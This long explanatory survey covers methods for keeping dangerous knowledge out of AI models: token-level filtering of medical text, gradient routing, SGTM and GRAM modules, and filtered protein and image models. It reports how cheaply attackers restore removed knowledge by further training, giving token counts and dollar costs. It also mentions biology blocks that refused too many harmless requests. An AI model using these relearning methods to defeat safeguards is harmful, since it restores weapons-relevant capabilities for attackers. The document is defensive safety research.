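Labels for individual tokens are not as easy to find or make as labelled documents. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a language model's internal activity at each token into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. They used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford dropped those with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained, covering subjects from health in general to research on a single drug.

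A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active at four or more standard deviations above their average. The program then extended the label to any neighbouring token with some activity on a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This second step is meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is clearly medical on its own.

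Running a model with 9 billion parameters over all the training text would take too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the words that show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may come after it. With 61 million parameters in each model, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.880 on web pages. The same kind of classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the much larger model that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filter, scored 0.812. The final version of the researchers' classifier scored 0.894.

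An autoencoder might not have suitable features for a weapons topic, so the researchers also tried having Claude label whole sentences or documents and giving every token the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly worse, which makes the method much easier to apply to a new subject.

### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain because small models know too little about weapons for anyone to measure whether they have lost that knowledge. They treated biology as the closest part of the retain domain. Medicine included virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text without medical documents, and with each of the two token methods.

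They first measured loss on scientific articles. They trained models of 521 million parameters and varied the strictness of the filters, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical articles, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology articles than document filtering did.

They summarise the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown. If *C*₁ is the amount of computation used to train a filtered model, and *C*₀ is the amount an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text, the slowdown is

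*C*₁ / *C*₀.

A filter that does nothing has a slowdown of 1. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both figures rose with model size, so the filters worked better on larger models.

These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in model size. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the trend line beyond the models that the researchers trained. The exact number is uncertain, but token removal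 clearly had a much larger effect than document filtering.

Loss is also a slightly unfair measure because masking acts on it directly, so the researchers post-trained their largest models and asked them questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on Indian and American medical exam questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American exam and on the medical parts of MMLU. Biology scores fell slightly with token filtering, and scores on unrelated subjects didn't change.

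In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' answers to common health questions. With token filtering, answers were 10 times less likely to be correct and 4 times less likely to be relevant or fluent, according to the paper's text. A caption in the paper gives different figures, up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and fluency. The models handled general instructions about as well as they did without filtering.

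The wrong answers were often confident, which is worse for a user than a refusal. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal defined a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

### Resistance to further training

Rathi and Radford also trained each model further on medical articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they used RMU, a post-training method that pushes a model's internal activity on a topic towards a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing removal took 13 times as many. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text, but most of that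 extra loss disappeared within a few training steps.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated token removal in much the same medical setting to compare it with their own method, which trains a model to predict medical text badly. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

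| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 100,000 |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pre-training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2,090,000 |

Token removal again beat document filtering, but only by a factor of about two. It also harmed performance on biology more than twice as much, so the ratio of medical to biological damage was about three to one for both methods. This result is less impressive than the original, but it doesn't refute the finding that token filtering is more selective, because Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the two filters to have the same effect on medicine.

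An attacker would also need only about 230,000 tokens, which is about as much text as two novels, or roughly 0.001% of the pre-training data. Token filtering is therefore not a durable safeguard, at least when measured by loss on medical articles. The effect lasted longer on medical questions, where the token-filtered model still scored lower than the document-filtered one after an attack with about 16 million tokens.

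### Label noise, thresholds and timing

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors, effectiveness fell sharply at first, then levelled off at higher error rates.

Making the filter stricter by lowering its threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on general text as the models grew, though they made every model somewhat worse on general text.

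Random classification errors probably do less harm than the errors real classifiers make. A classifier that makes mistakes at random will still catch most mentions of any given fact, whereas one that consistently fails to recognise a branch of a subject can let the model learn that branch in full. Nobody has tested how much this matters for token filtering.

Starting the masking 40% of the way through pre-training made it about ten times less effective than masking throughout, as one might expect, since the model had already read a large share of the medical text by then. Rathi and Radford infer from their timing results that a developer could filter the public version of a model, then use little compute to train the removed text back into a second version for trusted users. However, an attacker with the same text could also train it back into the public version.

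### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Research on toxicity suggests that a model must be trained on harmful material to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same is true of knowledge. They trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the experiment with three random starting points.

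The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The model with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused general questions almost as often as health questions. It did better when refusing meant producing a single special token, but still slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

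The improvement probably occurs because the model only has to detect that a question contains words it was never trained on. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive posts mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless text and are abusive because of how those words are combined. Models therefore have to learn to recognise abuse from examples, and more examples seem to help. Li and colleagues looked at the 50 words closest to their models' internal direction for toxicity. About 6 were toxic in the model trained on clean text, compared with 11 in the model also trained on 4chan posts.

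For toxicity, masking may be the better of the two token methods, because the model can still read the flagged text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested this on OLMo 1B, a model trained on text filtered for toxicity. They replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of pre-training with toxic Reddit posts and masked the loss on sentences that a classifier flagged as possibly or definitely toxic. The model was better at recognising toxic comments than one trained on the same posts without masking, and wrote much less toxic text. The advantage remained after post-training on 150,000 examples. Training only on the harmless sentences from the posts didn't improve recognition.

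There is also evidence that ignorance does not make refusal easier. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token before hazardous sentences in biology papers and trained existing models further on the papers. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions with the token and refuse them without it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while one trained only to refuse hazardous questions refused 97. They also varied the share of hazardous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, although the correlation over 24 runs was moderate, at 0.54.

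The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In the first experiment, a model could do well by refusing anything unfamiliar, since the general questions had nothing to do with medicine, whereas in the second it had to tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford found a similar limit in their small models. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text, but they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease than classifiers applied to the unfiltered model. Token removal should therefore make it easier to refuse a whole missing subject, but not to refuse selectively within it. Like other kinds of labelling, marking also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it doesn't suit open models.

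### From medicine to other targets

Medicine is an unusually convenient stand-in for dangerous knowledge because it has a large vocabulary of its own and plenty of labelled examples and exam questions. But a narrow weapons topic may share nearly all its vocabulary with legitimate research. The filter also flags tokens that are about medicine, which aren't always the ones a model learns medicine from. A passage on statistics or laboratory technique could help a model with a dangerous task without containing any token that a classifier would flag.

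The other big uncertainty is model size. The trend up to 1.8 billion parameters is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse in much larger models, which might learn enough from the few examples the filter misses. Labelling could also become harder. The models that supplied the labels here were far more capable than the ones being trained, and a developer training a new leading model would have no such model to label its data.

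The medical experiments also provide little evidence about propensities. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for misalignment, but they didn't test this. The most relevant evidence comes from work on privacy.

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, used loss masking against both private data and habits, without training a classifier on labelled examples. An existing public model reads the training text, and a program calculates how surprising each short run of *n* tokens is to it:

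−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*x*ⱼ | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁),

where the sum covers the tokens in the run and *P* is the public model's probability. The program masks the loss on runs that score above a threshold. A password should score high, because nothing in the text before it makes it predictable.

Two tests of masking used synthetic computer code. In the first, after ordinary pre-training, an attacker who knew the first three-quarters of a private value could approximately recover the rest in 97% of cases, given 128 attempts. Masking cut this to 18% at a medium setting and 2% at the strictest, while masking the same number of tokens at random left it above 90%. In the second test, the code came from ten invented programmers, each with a harmless habit such as separating statements with semicolons. Masking reduced the share of tasks on which the trained model showed the habit from 32% to between 4%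 and 8%. Random masking reduced it to between 14% and 15% at a similar level of coding ability.

Token filtering can reduce a habit, at least when the habit consists of particular tokens that a program can find, such as semicolons. Flattery and deception use ordinary words in ordinary order, and a public model wouldn't assign them unusually low probability. The same is true of facts about viruses that the model has already learned from published papers, so selecting tokens by their low probability is a poor fit for most weapons knowledge.

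## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of the model

Filtering a subject out of the training data removes it for every user, including vaccine researchers who need virology and security teams who need to know how attacks work. The model also still learns from any dangerous documents the filter misses. Some researchers have tried to solve both problems by keeping all the text and using labels to control which of the model's parameters each piece of text can update. If this works, the dangerous knowledge collects in a known part of the model, which the developer can delete for most users and keep for a few.

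Developers now mostly vary access to dangerous knowledge by screening a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because hackers could use it, then in June released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocks responses on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology (The Straits Times, *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology*, 2026). By August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Screening also leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker who gets past the screening can use all of it. Training a separate filtered model for each level of access would be safer, but five levels would take five training runs.

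### Gradient routing

During training, a program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on the current text. It uses this quantity, called the gradient, to adjust the parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which multiplies some gradients by a number that depends on the document's label. Multiplying a parameter's gradient by 0 stops that parameter from learning from that document.

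Suppose a toy model has one general parameter, *G*, and one dedicated parameter, *D*. Its answer to a question about a security flaw is *G* + *D*, and the correct answer is 1. Two training documents contain this answer, but only one is labelled as dangerous. After each document, every parameter that is allowed to change moves by half the remaining error.

| Step | *G* | *D* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
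| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled document (only *D* learns) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled document (both learn) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Developer deletes *D* | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A filter would have deleted the labelled document but missed the unlabelled one, and the model would have learned the whole answer from it. With routing, *D* already supplies half the answer when the unlabelled document arrives, so *G* has less error left to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is the main reason to expect routing to handle missing labels better than filtering does. The effect depends on the order of the documents, because *G* would have learned more if the unlabelled one had come first.

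The team found signs of absorption in real language models. In one model, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal activity, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension. They also trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove the topic of forests and trees from it. When some of the stories on that topic were unlabelled, routing removed the topic better than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the other stories.

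Removal was less selective in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 words and word parts related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to dedicated parameters. Deleting those parameters initially damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.7 on biology text and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. The team then repaired the model with a little training on web text, and tried to restore its biology knowledge by training it on two biology examples. Biology loss ended up 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

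### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a few of the model's internal units for the target topic and treats text in three ways.

| Label | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target topic | All | Dedicated only |
| Confidently safe | General only | General only |
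| Uncertain or missing | All | All |

Training on safe text with the dedicated parameters switched off prepares the model to work without them. The earlier method blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let some general parameters learn from the target text. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the unwanted ones.

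The team tested missing labels with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general parameters. With a filter, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

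Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but this is a narrow range. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because most of its words are different. The team chose the unlabelled stories at random, and randomly missing labels are probably easier to handle than a real classifier's mistakes.

Their test on Wikipedia was more realistic. They trained models with 254 million parameters and tried to remove knowledge of biology. The labels gave only each article's main topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. A weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as these models do, as a percentage of its full training.

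| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues put its loss of general knowledge, compared with an unfiltered model, at 5% of training compute in one place and 6% in another. The loss is about 14% compared with the weak filter, because the filtered models were trained on more general text with the same compute and so did better than the unfiltered one. A developer who chose SGTM over the weak filter would also lose a third of the effective training on medicine and related sciences. The weak filter had already removed most of the biology, so the developer would accept both losses to remove more of it.

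The case for SGTM is therefore strongest when the remaining few per cent matters. Shilov and colleagues think it could matter in large models, but their own models were too small to test this.

Relearning biology took about as long after SGTM as after filtering. The team trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. This took 92 million biology tokens for SGTM and the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for the post-training method RMU. The original collection had about 137 million biology tokens. Some of SGTM's apparent resistance came from its being a slightly worse model overall. When compared with less-trained versions of the filtered models that had the same general loss, it resisted relearning about as well as the weak filter.

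SGTM should also let a developer offer two levels of access from one training run, by keeping a copy with nothing deleted. However, the developer has to choose between making that copy good at biology and removing biology thoroughly from the other. In the standard setting, the full copy was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Looser masking and more dedicated units raised this to 70%, but the version with biology deleted was then still at 12%, higher than with either filter.

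### GRAM: a module for each field

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons for each dual-use subject (one with both beneficial and harmful uses) to every layer of the network. For an input *x*, the part of the layer that GRAM changes produces

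core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + … + *m*ₖ × moduleₖ(*x*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen at this point, but in the main experiments the team froze it only half of the time. Trials on children's stories compared these settings using a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. Freezing the core every time gave it a ratio of 0.90 on general text and 0.69 on deleted topics. Never freezing it raised these ratios to 0.97 and 0.89.

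The main comparison used models with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The team compared one GRAM model in five configurations, each with at most one module switched on, to five models trained on filtered data. The GRAM configurations roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subject they kept and on the subjects they lacked, using a fifth of the training compute.

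They also held up about as well when trained further on half a million tokens from a missing subject. MaxEnt, a post-training method that makes a model's predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect under this attack.

A simpler method did equally well in this comparison. It trains a model on general text only, then teaches it each subject through LoRA, a small add-on that leaves the original parameters unchanged. But GRAM's four modules worked together when all were turned on, while the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another. GRAM also performed better when labels were missing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes something close to this LoRA approach for trusted users.

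To test how the methods cope with missing labels, the team removed half of the labels from the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. On unlabelled text, GRAM used and trained the core and every module. With all the modules deleted, its compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. This is the best evidence so far that routing can beat filtering on realistic subjects, although the team had to shrink the modules to get this result and again removed labels at random.

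Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, but still did better on it than smaller models did. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure at 5 billion parameters made GRAM's performance on the retained subject look better than it was.

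Larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, but the attack used half a million tokens whatever the model's size. That was roughly a fifth of the virology text the smallest model had trained on, and about 0.2% of the virology text the largest had trained on. A real attacker could collect more text to attack a larger model.

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to pick the dangerous subjects before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own random combination of neurons, so that a developer could remove any article after training. This worked in a model with a billion parameters and didn't lower its scores on four standard benchmarks. However, removing one article didn't remove facts that also appeared in others. Removing single articles suits a copyright claim or a privacy request,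 but knowledge useful for weapons is usually spread over many papers, and the developer would have to find and remove all of them.

### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has shown that removing a module stops a model from doing anything dangerous. The SGTM and GRAM experiments measured next-token prediction, and most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English. In GRAM's test on children's stories, the average compute ratio on deleted topics was still 0.77, yet removing a module changed what the model wrote. Given a story opening about a strange whirring sound, it continued with an alien when the module was on and with tiny robots when it was off. A modest change in loss can therefore accompany a clear change in content, but a developer can't determine from the loss whether the model could still help with a laboratory protocol.

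It is also unknown whether the separation survives post-training, which might spread knowledge from the modules into the core. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues expect the added complexity to deter developers. Cloud co-wrote all three main papers, so an independent team still needs to test the method.

Removing a module, like filtering, doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. Roland and colleagues say that a company running its own model can monitor prompts for this. A company that releases its model openly can't monitor prompts, but it could delete the modules before release. Keeping the modules for trusted users creates a risk that filtering doesn't, because anyone who steals the complete model gets the dangerous knowledge.

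### Attack and defence in computer security

The hardest problem is that harmful and useful abilities often depend on the same knowledge. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides work on a software flaw into analysis, proof of concept and exploit. In one example, poor error handling in PHP, a programming language for websites, could let a program write outside its allotted memory. An analysis explains the mistake, a proof of concept crashes PHP to show that the flaw is real, and an exploit uses the flaw to do something like run the attacker's code. Both a defender repairing the flaw and an attacker writing the exploit need the analysis.

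GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't separate defence from attack. It was trained on research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, so deleting it should make a model worse at both. But the core was trained on a large amount of ordinary code, which may be enough to teach a capable model how memory errors arise. The team didn't test whether a model without the module could still find or exploit a flaw.

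A developer could try to put only exploits in the module and leave analysis in the core. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work well. Harmless and harmful technical requests share so much vocabulary that a model represents them similarly in its early layers and separates them mainly in later ones. Even if the split worked, the core could still analyse the flaw, and an attacker might need little further training to make it write the exploit. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge. They claim only that routing could make this trade-off less severe than filtering does.

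The alternative is to remove the whole field and restore it for people with a good reason to use it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have. It pairs each offensive skill with a defensive one, so that writing malware, for example, is matched with building security tools. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes keeping offensive systems in audited environments and using them to train defensive systems for general release. Modules would suit either plan, since one model could serve approved users with the module and everyone else without it.

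Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts would probably work better for virology than for computer security. Relatively few people need advanced virology, and many of them work in institutions that a developer can check. Almost anyone who maintains software needs to understand its flaws, so a developer would have to vet a great many people or leave many defenders with a model that lacks this knowledge.

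## Filtering the data of protein and image models

Text is hard to filter because harmful and harmless knowledge share many words. Proteins are easier to sort because public databases record which ones come from viruses, and a classifier can at least check a picture for nudity or blood. Two studies from 2026 compared protein models and image generators trained with and without such filters, which gives some idea of which results on text also hold for other kinds of data.

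### Viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters, and so learns which changes a protein tolerates. This knowledge is useful for medicine and biotechnology but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

Developers usually release these models openly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), they have sometimes cited filtering as a reason this is safe. Wei, Siegel and Henderson had already warned in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering alone would not protect the DNA model Evo 2, but nobody had an unfiltered version to compare it with.

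*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the institute published with university researchers in October 2026, includes such a comparison. The team trained models based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. One filter removed all viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the entries in the database. A wider filter also removed any protein that closely resembled a viral one, bringing the total removed to 4.8%.

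The main measure was loss on proteins that the models had not seen. For a protein with *n* amino acids *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the loss is

−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | all the other amino acids),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid. The table shows how much each filter raised this loss on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Viral proteins removed | Similar proteins removed too |
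|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 |

At 3 billion parameters, a loss increase of 0.259 means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 23% less probability than the unfiltered model. Filtering had a very small side effect on non-viral proteins, where even the wider filter changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

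The team also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. The test compares a model's ranking of many mutations with a ranking based on laboratory measurements of how they change particular proteins. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both groups' scores rose by almost exactly the same amount.

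So the effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments. But the filtered models still got better at the removed subject as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones, as in the GRAM experiments.

The effect was also very uneven across viruses. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, about 78% of the added loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best. At 650 million parameters, the same filter raised the loss by 0.361 on a group of human viruses dominated by retroviruses, 0.070 on officially listed dangerous pathogens, and 0.008 on influenza A. A filter can't remove much ability if the unfiltered model has little, and ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins. A better model might lose more on the listed pathogens, but its developers would have to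 test those separately, since the average over all viruses could hide the difference.

### The cost of undoing the filter

The team then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins missing from their original training data, which brought average performance back to the unfiltered model's level at every size. For models trained with the wider filter, the computing power to recover the lost performance would cost about $1 at 150 million parameters, $15 at 650 million and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. At the same prices, pre-training the largest model would cost around $20,000.

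The restored model was slightly worse on non-viral proteins than a model trained on unfiltered data, but otherwise hard to distinguish from it. After both models learned to predict laboratory measurements, their final scores on new viral proteins differed by 0.001.

Even training on permitted data (measurements of non-viral proteins only) made the filtered model a little better at predicting the effects of viral mutations. The improvement equalled 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091.

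The team suggests that the rising cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose only in proportion to model size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost around 8,000 dollars, which would deter some people but not a well-funded group. So far the cost has risen faster than model size, but the team trained each model only once and tested only one design.

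### Why the text models seemed more durable

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered text models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the target topics. Computing cost doesn't explain the difference, because the protein team estimates that one such attack on a text model would cost only about $50.

The results may differ partly because the teams stopped at different points. The attack on the text models used about 300 million tokens, whereas the largest protein model fully recovered its loss somewhere between about 790 million and 1.3 billion tokens. If the protein team had stopped at 300 million, it too would have reported a remaining gap in loss, although the model's predictions of mutations recovered at roughly that point.

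The attackers also had very different data. They trained the protein models on every viral protein that the filters had removed, but the text models on only a small sample of the removed text. Christ Church, Oxford, which reported on the text experiment, says the attackers there used up to 25,000 papers. The simplest text filter had removed over 8% of the pre-training documents, probably tens of billions of tokens. Most of that was harmless, but even the part that the second classifier confirmed must have come to several billion tokens.

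The effect of filtering may also depend on the kind of data removed. Proteins of related viruses resemble one another, so a model trained on some of them gets better at predicting the rest, whereas a text model can't learn a fact about a virus from papers that don't mention that fact.

The two teams also measured different things. Further training directly reduces a model's loss on the kind of data it trains on, while the text experiment tested whether the model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment showed that loss can recover well before the ability to answer questions does. But this difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the protein models also recovered their ability to predict the effects of mutations, which the training did not directly teach.

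The data available to an attacker is probably the most important of these differences. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so the protein team reasonably excluded the effort of finding them from its estimate. Filtering therefore gives a protein model little protection, because anyone can download the missing data. If good text about weapons is as hard to assemble as O'Brien and colleagues think, filtering protects a text model mainly from people who lack that text. No team has yet trained a filtered text model on all the documents removed from its data and measured how quickly it recovers the missing knowledge.

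Filtering could still be useful for data that isn't public yet. Removing only some viral families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model reduced performance mainly on those families and had little effect on the others. A model whose developers never obtained a new virus's sequences would therefore probably do worse on that virus, and an attacker without the sequences could not easily fix this.

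### How DALL·E 2's filters removed women

OpenAI filtered the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, to remove graphic violence and sexual content. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its classifiers to miss as little of this content as possible because a developer can always teach a model more later but will struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

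OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with them and another without. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content, though OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men.

This happened because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that women appear in sexualised contexts online more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The word lists and toxicity classifiers that developers use to filter web text also remove more mentions of women than of men.

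OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, having shown it equal numbers from both, and gave each remaining image the weight

*P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image).

In OpenAI's example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a collection that is half cats and half dogs. The filtered collection is two thirds cats and one third dogs. Dividing each animal's original share by its filtered share gives a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 for each dog and (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75 for each cat. Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

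The weighting only works if the classifier is fairly weak. A strong one might learn exactly what the filter removes, instead of detecting broad groups of images that the filter has thinned out. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small image model, and the weighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%. Training the GLIDE model further with these weights made it behave much more like the unfiltered version.

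This is good evidence that reweighting can repair a side effect of filtering, but reweighting has limits. It restores the balance of the original data, including any bias in it. It also can't bring back the deleted pictures, so the model learns about women from fewer examples, each with more weight. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The finished system also relied on ChatGPT to refuse some requests.

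### How unsafe images affect a generator

OpenAI compared only filtered and unfiltered data, whereas Friedrich, Helff and colleagues varied the share of unsafe images in steps in *No Safe Dose* (May 2026). Their image generators had 1.2 billion parameters each, and most were trained on about 8 million images made by other generators. LlavaGuard, an automatic judge, classified 1.2% of these images as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sexual content. The team removed the unsafe images for one model and duplicated them for others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

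Each model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to provoke unsafe images. The last column shows the results after further training on a small set of safe, attractive pictures.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Provocative prompts | All prompts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
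| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 32.2% |

More unsafe images in training led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. The team describes the second row as a 17-fold amplification, because 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, compared with 20.6% of the output. This is misleading, since nine in ten prompts were meant to produce unsafe images. Unsafe output was already 16.6% for the model trained on no unsafe images, so the 1.2% added only four percentage points. With harmless prompts, the unsafe training images made no measurable difference.

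The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. But the model trained on the smaller collection also saw each image more often. To separate this effect from that of the unsafe share, the team trained a model with an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long, and its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This suggests that having more safe data helps a large developer only if it lowers the unsafe share.

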